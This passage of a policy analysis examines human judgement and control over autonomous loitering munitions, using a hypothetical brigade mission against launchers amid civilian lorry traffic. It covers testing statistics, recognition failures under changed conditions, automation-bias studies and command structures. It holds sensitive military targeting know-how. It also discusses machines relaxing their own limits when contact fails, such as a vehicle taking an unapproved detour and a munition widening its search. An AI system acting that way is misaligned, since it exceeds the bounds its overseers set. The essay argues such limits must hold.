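These arguments show that people can control a weapon without watching it, but not that they control every weapon they launch. If designing, tasking and launching a weapon were enough for control, even a landmine that killed a child years after a war would have been under human control. Deveraux uses mines as a precedent, quoting the military writer T. X. Hammes, who observes that a person designs a mine's trigger and chooses where to lay it. But he also acknowledges that mines sometimes kill people uninvolved in the fighting. Because even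 landmines meet this standard, it cannot help a commander decide whether to launch the brigade's munitions.

The more successful precedents are also much easier cases than the test mission. The 40 submunitions Work describes cover about 1,500 by 500 feet, where an operator has already picked out a group of targets. The test mission covers more than 5,000 times that area. Work also describes the Captor, an American mine from 1979 that waited in deep water for submarines and ignored surface ships, with no civilian objects around it. Horowitz suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to use accountably on a "cleaner" battlefield, and the test mission does not fit that description because its area includes busy roads.

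Article 36 (2016) considers control at launch insufficient for a different reason. It calls for control over individual attacks that includes a chance to intervene in time, which greater accuracy could not provide.

### What certification and restrictions add

In reply to the landmine objection, Deveraux argues that every weapon is under human control, but that a launch involves appropriate human judgement only if certified staff planned it and an authorised commander ordered it within the restrictions. An untrained crew that released munitions with no limits would not meet this requirement. Deveraux can therefore use the judgement requirement, though not his claim about control, to reject some launches.

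Certification also helps meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because it should put someone in the chain who understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. But for the test mission, that person would need to know about the munition's trouble with lorries, which a general qualification may not cover.

Deveraux wants policy to affirm that if certified staff plan a lawful attack, their planning satisfies the need for human judgement. Staff could follow every step, badly underestimate the traffic, and still meet that standard. He takes the idea largely from Work, who holds that human judgement is sufficient when a strike follows from a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. But CNAS published that principle alongside another, which requires anyone who authorises such a weapon to have enough information about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings,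 including whether civilians are present. Deveraux draws on Work's advice about training but leaves this requirement off his checklist. Adding it would protect the lorry drivers more than any of the three existing items does.

Treating the plan as complete also raises a legal difficulty. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, not to its class. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and identifying the individual target.

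Before launch, the brigade can determine that launchers are lawful targets, but it cannot identify the individual vehicles because the munitions have not detected them yet. The ICRC holds that the person activating such a weapon must discharge the duty to verify targets before launch, but Sari concludes that nobody can fully do so at that point. He adds that the commander could not complete a proportionality assessment at launch either, because it depends on having verified the target.

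Sari treats verification as work that people and weapons can divide, so his argument is not a case for a ban. But it counts against the idea that a good plan contains all the judgement an attack needs. The munition has to finish the verification, so a commander who does not know how reliably it can do that has little basis for launching it.

### Other ways of deciding in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes more demanding control before launch. After working with an autonomous weapon in trials, exercises and simulations, commanders would write an "advance control directive" for it, modeled on the medical directives in which patients record which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide. The simulations would slow down fast weapons and speed up slow ones so that people could follow what the weapons did.

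The brigade's staff could watch dozens of simulated three-hour flights, each compressed into a few minutes, and see which lorries the munitions attacked. They would understand much better what they were authorising. The medical comparison is limited, because a patient decides about their own treatment, while the commander would be deciding about the lives of lorry drivers who have agreed to nothing. Devitt also leaves others to work out the specific legal limits and risk assessments for each weapon.

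*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, would instead use orders that soldiers already know. "Weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows them to fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly. The harder it is to distinguish targets from civilians, the stricter the order would have to be. A commander might choose "free" or "tight" for warships in a strait with little civilian traffic, but would have to use "hold" in a crowded city, where a person would authorise every strike.

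Unlike Deveraux's checklist, this scheme could rule out a launch because of the surroundings. If the roads in the test mission were classed as "hold", the brigade could not send the munitions, because jamming would prevent anyone from authorising their strikes. Under "tight", the brigade could send them, provided a match with the launcher profile counted as positive identification. The American Mind does not specify how reliable a match would have to be, so the brigade would again need the munitions' error rate among lorries.

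## What test data can and cannot show about a mission

Whether it uses the readiness gates, the risk matrices or Deveraux's checklist, the brigade still needs to know how often its munitions mistake a lorry for a launcher. The army can estimate this from tests, but it needs a very large number of trials to establish that an error is rare, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

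### How many trials a rare error needs

Suppose the army shows a munition 300 different lorries and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. Its error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If the probability of a mistake is p for each lorry, and the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of no mistakes in 300 trials is about 5 per cent, so the test can rule out only rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

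Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a general upper bound of about 3/n. The true error rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone cannot show that. A single mistake in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

The estimates for the test mission used error rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 looks. Testers would need about 30,000 error-free trials to support the first rate and 300,000 to support the second. If the commander wants at most a 5 per cent chance of hitting any lorry during the mission, the army needs about 58 error-free trials for every look the munitions will take at a lorry. Ten munitions that each look at 400 lorries would require about 234,000 trials.

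These numbers are large but may be achievable, because civilian lorries are easy to find. One flight without a warhead over roads with 400 lorries provides up to 400 trials, so 75 flights could provide 30,000 if each encountered different lorries. Simulators could provide many more, but a bound calculated from simulated trials applies only to simulated lorries.

### Why half the detections could be wrong

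Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can make many detections wrong when lorries greatly outnumber launchers. The test mission has 4 launchers and 400 lorries. Suppose the munitions detect 95 per cent of launchers and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of lorries, that they divide up the area so that they see each vehicle once, and that their errors are independent. On average, they then make 3.8 correct detections and 4 false ones, so about half of all detections are wrong.

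The table shows how the result changes with the traffic and the false-alarm rate.

| Launchers | Lorries | False-alarm rate | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 1% | 3.8 | 4 | 49% |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 4 | 400 | 0.01% | 3.8 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 1% | 3.8 | 0.04 | 99% |

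The last row could describe a trial on a range where the army parks equal numbers of launchers and lorries. The testers would find that 99 per cent of the munition's detections were correct, but over the brigade's roads half of its detections would be wrong. Its overall accuracy is no better guide, because in the first row it classifies about 400 of the 404 vehicles correctly and its makers could truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate.

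The share of detections that are correct also falls as the munitions destroy launchers. There are ten munitions and about four launchers, so once all the launchers are destroyed, any munitions still flying have only lorries and wrecks to find. The army can measure the detection and false-alarm rates beforehand, but the brigade has to supply the numbers of launchers and lorries in its area.

### When trials repeat one another

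The 3/n rule depends on the trials being independent. Filming ten lorries from 30 directions each gives 300 images, but if the munition's mistakes depend mainly on the type of lorry, the army has tested something closer to ten cases. Ten trials without a mistake leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the error rate.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose image model, with no special training for the task, could name the type of military vehicle in 289 images from three publicly available videos from Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81 per cent on the first video, 45 per cent on the second, which was of low quality, and 88 per cent on the third. Accuracy over all the images works out at about 78 per cent, which hides the low accuracy on the second video.

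Images from one video share the same camera, weather and road, so for predicting a new mission the set is closer to three trials than to 289. Three trials are too few to estimate how often a mission will resemble the second video. Alblas and colleagues were testing a way to find errors, not trying to build the best possible classifier, so their figures are not the error rates of any weapon used in Ukraine.

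Combat use does not automatically produce such rates. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that reportedly uses AI to choose targets, among the weapons widely deployed in Ukraine. Even a complete count of its hits would not give a false-alarm rate. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many civilian vehicles the Lancet had scanned but not attacked, and what it had hit in strikes that nobody observed.

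### New terrain, weather and viewing angles

Even with 30,000 independent trials, the bound applies only to the kind of conditions tested. If the army flew every trial over farmland in summer, the bound does not apply to a town in winter. Several recent studies have measured how much performance can fall when conditions change.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested software that identifies vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground in any weather, day or night. The main data came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a neural network on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Shaya then repeated the experiment with the vehicle blanked out of every image, and again with most of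 the background blanked out.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training settings | Accuracy in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and a margin of ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time. In familiar settings, the network could identify three-quarters of the vehicles from the background alone, much as the wolf-recognising software relied on snow. In new settings, the background caused errors, and accuracy rose when Shaya removed most of it. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points the network had lost, so reliance on the background explains only part of the drop.

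The fall from 97 to 23 per cent overstates the danger for the test mission in one respect, because the network had to choose among 40 types, including 13 cars, and confusing one car with another counted as an error. Telling a launcher from a lorry should be easier. But other networks also scored poorly. In the dataset's official results for the same change of setting, comparable networks scored between 13 and 34 per cent, and in Shaya's own test a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images reached only 17 per cent.

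The radar's downward viewing angle also matters. When Shaya trained a network on a single angle and tested it at that same angle, it scored between 83 and 89 per cent. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, because there were then fewer images for each angle. Testers would therefore need to record the munition's viewing angle as well as the terrain and the weather.

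In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9 per cent of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22 per cent when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. It labelled about 90 per cent of them as one of the other 30 types. An army with many aerial pictures of launchers but few of local lorries would have a similar gap in its training data, and its munitions might mistake lorries for launchers. Shaya's network could not answer "unknown", so a munition that could decline to identify a vehicle might do better.

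Studies of ordinary cameras have found similar weaknesses. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded at military sites in France and Norway. None of the software had been trained on this footage. The best version had an average precision of 29.3 per cent, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. All the software did badly on objects that look small from the air, as a distant lorry would to a munition's camera.

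Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on ground footage. One version of the software's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on aerial footage and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on ground footage. Liezenga and colleagues caution that all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so differences between the sites may have affected the comparison. Some low scores also reflected trivial errors, such as leaving the gun barrel out of a tank's outline. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need training data from the military setting itself.

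Detectors improve with more suitable data. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, adapted detectors to new regions using less detailed labels than full training requires. Their method improved precision by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region. The brigade could benefit from this method if it had pictures of the mission area in time.

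Weather can matter as much as place. When Alblas and colleagues added artificial snow, rain, blur and blacked-out strips to photographs of dogs, the accuracy of breed-recognition software fell from 90 to 38 per cent. Some of these distortions were severe, and results for dogs may not apply to lorries, but the accuracy fell even though training pictures of dog breeds are plentiful. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather so that developers can measure such losses before a flight.

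### Enemies who adapt and software that changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases in the mission will be much like those in the trials. An enemy, unlike terrain or weather, may change those cases deliberately to defeat the munition. An enemy who learns how the munition identifies targets can find the one case in 10,000 that it gets wrong and reproduce it repeatedly, for example by building decoys or making launchers resemble lorries. The error rate measured in the trials is then a poor guide to the error rate in the next mission.

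*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes experiments in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. People would not make that mistake, so human testers may not think to check for it. Trials against a team that tries to fool the munition can find some of these weaknesses, but the enemy has more time to look and needs to find only one.

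A software update raises a different problem because the clean trials were run on the old version. The update may correct the munition's errors with lorries carrying pipes but introduce new ones with tankers. Unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect recognition, they have to restart the count of clean trials from zero. They can cheaply replay recorded flights through the new software, but this won't show how it handles conditions missing from the recordings.

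Updates can also fit the software too closely to its tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If developers keep adjusting it to improve those results, it may get worse in the tropics even as its test scores rise. An army can guard against this by keeping some test sites and recordings from the developers until the final trial.

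### Faults that identical weapons share

Ten munitions with the same software will probably reach the same conclusion about a lorry, even if soldiers would disagree about it. Scharre points out that a flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. He cites the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when all the onboard computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

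The 33 per cent chance of a mistaken strike, at one error in 10,000 looks, assumed that all 4,000 looks were independent. If the munitions share a fault and all misjudge the same lorries, there are in effect only 400 independent looks, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The average number of errors per mission stays the same, so the errors come in clusters. The brigade would have many missions without a mistake and then one in which several munitions targeted lorries of the same kind.

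Scharre therefore wants armies to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do before anyone could correct them. The brigade's ten munitions can each strike once, so they can make at most ten strikes. If an army launched a thousand along a whole front, a single unexpected condition could affect them all, even if their average error rate was low. For the same reason, firing ten copies of a munition in a trial tests their manufacture well but is a poor substitute for ten different tests of their software.

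### What the technical replies solve

Some defenders of these weapons think the danger is exaggerated. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that the common concerns overlook how militaries use weapons as part of a larger process for applying force, and that the resulting risk to civilians and friendly troops is low. An article from NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, points to the American joint weapons safety review and to established reliability engineering methods. A larger process catches errors if someone in it can still act on them. In the test mission, nobody can do so after launch, so protection has to come from what the army does beforehand or builds into the munition.

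The brigade can best guard against changed conditions by using the munitions only over terrain, in weather and at angles that the trials covered. Shaya proposes that software compare each image's viewing angle with those of its training images and refer the case to an analyst if the difference is large. The brigade's munitions cannot contact an analyst, but they could hold their fire. Limiting the search area can also reduce the number of lorries per launcher. If the brigade could confine the search to an area containing all 4 launchers but only 40 of the lorries, the share of detections that were correct would rise from about half to 90 per cent.

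Such limits also cap the damage from a fault. Scharre compares the HARM, an American missile that flies at a known or likely radar for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw in their recognition software, the Harpy would be more dangerous because it has more time and a larger area in which to find a wrong target. But limits protect only against differences that somebody has thought of. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to use a tunnel because a bridge is closed. If its designers described only the bridge, the car is outside its limits even though it is on a sensible route.

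Staged fielding is a way to address the shortage of realistic data. The army could begin with a few munitions in areas with little traffic, examine every strike, and move to busier roads only if the results were good. This limits the harm from a shared fault, because few munitions are in the air when it first appears. But it is a slow way to show that errors are rare. After ten missions without a mistake, the chance of a mistake on the next could still be as high as 26 per cent, and a good record on quiet roads is weak evidence of how the munitions would perform on busy ones.

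Monitoring addresses changes that occur after testing. For example, a munition might detect that fog has degraded its images and stop searching. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) evaluates detectors designed to recognise such degradation, using clear scenes and scenes with dense fog, heavy snow or heavy rain. The main tests leave out milder weather because it is harder to classify as normal or adverse. A munition that passed these tests might therefore recognise a snowstorm but overlook a light haze that makes a lorry's load resemble a launcher.

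Monitoring a weapon's error rate in use is harder, because often nobody knows the right answers. One shortcut is to estimate performance from the software's own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that common methods for doing this tend to overestimate performance when conditions shift, which is when an army most needs the estimate. The paper proposes a correction that compares the outputs with the mix of categories in the training data. That may help with some shifts, but it could mislead an army that trained its software on equal numbers of launchers and lorries and then used it over the brigade's roads, where the mix is different.

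Automatic abort limits the harm when the other measures fail. According to Defense One (2015), software "kill switches" help only if the communications links work and the weapon still responds to commands. A timer or boundary built into the munition works without a link, but it does not protect lorries inside the permitted area.

To protect those lorries, the munition needs a sign that something is wrong. It could survey the area before attacking, count the objects it classifies as launchers, and abort if there are far more than the brigade expects. If a fault made it classify every tenth lorry as a launcher, it would count about 44 where the brigade expected 4, and it would abort. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would count about eight, half of them lorries, and the brigade might attribute the difference to poor intelligence.

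## How far a commander's judgement can be relied on

Even if the army had flown its munitions over thousands of lorries, the test results would not settle whether to launch them. The brigade's commander would still have to make three judgements:

- **Fit of the evidence:** whether the trials resemble today's conditions. If the army tested the munitions on dry roads, the results may not hold after a night of snow.
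- **Excessive harm:** whether the expected harm to the lorry drivers is excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying the launchers.
- **Acceptance of risk:** whether a lawful attack is worth the danger that remains to civilians, soldiers and the mission.

A commander may be good at one of these judgements and poor at another. Whether the evidence fits the mission is largely a factual question, and an engineer may know better than any officer whether snow affects the software. Judging whether harm is excessive requires a legal comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, which have no common unit. Deciding whether to accept a risk means setting priorities, which is an ordinary part of a commander's job.

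### The case for relying on commanders

Someone has to decide whether to deploy the weapon, and the alternatives to the commander are weak. The brigade's staff may know that refugees started using the main road this morning, which the officials who approved the munition years earlier cannot. As Just Security points out, no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts, so someone has to weigh the remaining uncertainty against the needs of the operation.

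Additional Protocol I also places the main duties of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A commander who has a doubt can shrink the area or cancel the launch, while an engineer with the same doubt can usually only advise.

Commanders also have long practice in making decisions despite shells that scatter, bombs that fail to explode and intelligence that goes out of date, but this experience is less useful for the brigade's munitions. A shell that misses usually lands fairly near its aim point, and an observer can often report where. A munition that mistakes a lorry for a launcher may strike many kilometres from the nearest launcher, with nobody watching. The commander may never find out about the mistake, and people learn to judge a risk well mainly by finding out when they were wrong.

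### The reasonable commander standard

Lawyers commonly assess an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a version of this test in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

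The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. If the brigade had good evidence that its munitions rarely misidentify lorries as launchers, a mistaken strike would not by itself make the decision to use them unreasonable. But a commander who left a worrying test report unread could not plead ignorance of its contents.

The standard can rule out the worst decisions, but it often cannot identify the best one because reasonable commanders can disagree. It also depends heavily on what the commander knows. If nobody tells the commander that the munitions confuse lorries carrying pipes with launchers, using them may look reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders who use decision-support software receive enough information about its training, testing and risks to meet the standard. The same advice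 makes sense for the munitions. A reasonable commander who received no error rate for lorries would presumably ask for one.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, says the reasonable commander test still applies when AI recommends a target. But it finds nothing in published Australian doctrine about how a commander with seconds to decide should meet the test.

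### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence that the system is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

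People who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. Other effects were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people switch more often by 1.7 percentage points, and making the task harder did so by 3.5 points.

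Switching is not always a mistake, though, because the advice could be right. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, even though they had no time limit. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to follow a well-tested aid. The results are therefore a better measure of people's willingness to rely on AI than of excessive reliance.

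In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the right answer from the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
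|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice from an "extensively tested" source, human or AI | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a source still undergoing testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

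On both measures of automation bias, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. AI background had no significant effect in that analysis, so it is unclear whether learning about AI made the cadets more careful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

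They also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, but this is probably an overestimate. They counted a round as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch. The analysis included 1,592 rounds for the public, about the number expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice. Many participants who kept their answer may have done so because the AI agreed with it.

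*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 experienced Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI for Military Support* that the participants were strongly averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

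In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He varied the features of imaginary AI systems and measured how each affected the officers' trust. They trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and operated under some human control and international oversight. They also tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. These officers are the closest of the groups to senior commanders, but the survey covered AI for strategic decisions and did not test whether they would notice a mistake.

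### From operators to commanders

Past accidents show that operators can trust automated systems too much or too little. Failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the mistaken shootings of 2003, which killed three people. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

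The operators were only partly to blame for the Patriot accidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The military's established practice of using automatic settings by default made the accidents more likely. Commanders can therefore cause automation bias in others through the settings and procedures they choose, even if they never look at the screen.

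The experiments mostly resemble an operator's work, since participants judged one picture or recommendation at a time. In the test mission, the commander decides once, with a staff to help and perhaps several hours to think, which should prevent some careless errors. But a commander who wrongly accepts a test report exposes the lorries to all 4,000 looks, and nobody can correct the mistake after launch. By comparison, one vehicle is endangered when an operator wrongly accepts a recommendation.

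The most relevant result for commanders may be that the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more. However, the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description did not predict its accuracy, and the cadets had no test report to examine. The result shows that future officers care about testing, but not that they would notice if a system had been tested on the wrong roads.

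The Israeli result is encouraging for the judgement about excessive harm, because it suggests that military personnel become more cautious when they expect a strike to harm civilians. But they first have to know about the danger, and the brigade's commander will not see any lorry drivers on a screen before launch. The staff would have to estimate the chance of hitting one and include it in the briefing.

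### Time pressure and the first number

In a hypothetical scenario in The Cove's article, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The commander has never met the people who prepared the intelligence and has no standard procedure for checking it.

How often this happens in real wars is disputed. In 2024, journalists reported that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds approving each recommendation from Lavender, a system that helps identify suspected fighters. The Israeli military rejected this account. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the crucial judgement when they set that level, before operators reviewed any names.

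The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that decision-support systems can increase the scale and pace at which armed forces find and attack lawful targets. A commander may then have more launches to review each day and examine the later ones less carefully.

The brigade can reduce this pressure because its main decision comes before the munitions take off. The staff could agree the day before on what would cancel the mission, such as a traffic count above a set limit or weather not covered by the trials. When a launcher appeared, they would then only have to check those conditions, rather than debate the limits and risk losing the target.

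A risk score causes a different problem if the commander sees it too early. People's estimates tend to stay too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose officials accepted a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken strike for an area with 20 lorries, and the commander sees that figure first. Today the area has 400 lorries, which raises the chance to 33 per cent. The commander knows the roads are much busier but might raise the estimate to only 5 or 10 per cent.

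None of these experiments measured anchoring on a mission risk score, so its effect on commanders is uncertain. Still, two precautions would take little effort. The staff could recalculate the score for today's traffic before showing it to anyone, and the commander could write down how the trials differ from the mission before seeing the score. The commander's notes would also help with facts that the score leaves out, such as whether the drivers have another road. The Cove cites the analyst Peter Layton, who warns that AI favours what people can quantify over what they cannot.

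### Risks that other people bear

Even a conscientious commander is a questionable judge of how much civilian risk to accept, because the brigade gets the benefit while the lorry drivers face much of the danger.

The two mistakes also have very different consequences for the commander. If the commander holds the munitions back and a launcher shoots down an aircraft, everyone in the brigade will hear about it, and a superior may demand an explanation. If a munition kills a lorry driver deep in enemy territory, nobody on the commander's side may know. After enough missions, the commander will have seen many losses that followed from holding back, but hardly any of the wrongful deaths caused by launching.

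Other influences could make a commander reluctant to launch. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. The officers in Lushenko's study also cared about civilian harm. But an army can easily override such reluctance, for example by requiring a signed explanation for every refusal and none for a launch. Officers who care about civilian harm also still need an estimate of the danger to civilians.

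These incentives matter less when the commander's own soldiers are at risk, because the brigade will know about its losses and suffer from them. The case for involving someone who gains less from the attack is stronger when civilians are at risk.

### Training, advice and a second approver

Training might improve commanders' judgement, as the cadets' results suggest, but a short course on AI could make it worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none. The experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so it suggests this risk but does not establish it. It would be safer to train commanders on the particular weapon and include exercises in which the test report is misleading. For example, an instructor could give them excellent test results from empty roads and see whether they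 ask about traffic.

Better displays might also help. The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations can lead people to think harder about a recommendation. But *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army research paper, cautions that little evidence supports the common assumption that labelling objects on a screen improves decisions. An explanation would also have to address the relevant weakness in the recommendation. Highlighting a launcher's outline, for example, doesn't show how often lorries have the same outline.

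Independent advice can fill gaps in the commander's knowledge. The Cove proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask, including whether the target can be identified as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. For the test mission, the answer would be that the brigade has identified a type of target but no individual vehicles. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds, which is a good way to bring out unspoken doubts.

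A lawyer cannot usually judge whether the trial results still hold in snow or from a different camera angle. The brigade also needs advice from someone who understands the trials, preferably someone from outside the brigade whose career doesn't depend on destroying the launchers. If that adviser finds that the trials don't cover the mission, the commander should not be able to overrule the finding just because the need is urgent. The commander could still change the plan to fit the trials, or ask a superior to accept the uncertainty openly.

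The Cove also suggests a second approver when the likely civilian harm is above a set level or an ally's system made the recommendation. Suppose each of two people would accept wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, as the cadets did. If their errors were independent, both would accept it about 0.7 per cent of the time. But if both read the same one-page summary, they would probably make the same mistake, and the second approval would add little. The second approver should see the underlying test results and decide before learning the first person's answer. If a brigade underestimates the traffic, its estimate of civilian harm may also fall below the level that requires a second approver.

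### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to change the commander's role instead of checking it more closely. They take the title phrase from Devitt but base their proposal on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leave them to work out how. A human commander would give a machine its purpose, constraints and tolerance for risk. The machine would make its own decisions within those bounds, even if it lost contact.

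The proposal has the advantage of not needing a radio link, and it uses a relationship that officers already understand. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot share the mutual trust that mission command requires between people, but they think a commander's confidence in the machine's performance within set bounds may be enough.

In one example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

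Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle relaxes its own limits when contact fails. In an evacuation, this is probably what everyone would want, but in an attack the same freedom could be disastrous. A munition that had found no launcher after three hours might search for another ten minutes, or widen its area slightly, because the purpose of the mission was to destroy launchers. Limits on a weapon's time, area and targets therefore have to hold when contact fails.

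They also consider machines well suited to accepting risk because machines can calculate it. A munition might calculate a 4 per cent chance that the vehicle below is a civilian lorry, but a person still has to decide whether 4 per cent is acceptable. A commander who decides this before launch has to give the munition a firm limit, and needs evidence that its calculations are accurate on the kind of roads where it will be used.

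## Whether the tools improve transparency and accountability

Suppose one of the brigade's munitions kills a lorry driver. Before the launch, the commander needed to know how often the munitions misidentify lorries as launchers. Investigators now need to know what this munition detected and who made which decisions. The driver's family and the public need to know that the strike happened and whether anyone is investigating it.

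The tools for assessing mission risk mainly serve the commander. They leave some evidence for investigators and very little for the public. Official commitments to transparency also favour military personnel over the public. The US directive requires the technology in autonomous weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", as Deveraux points out. A political declaration on military AI, drafted by the United States, similarly asks for methods and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. Fifty-four states had endorsed it when West (2024) analysed its accountability provisions in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*.

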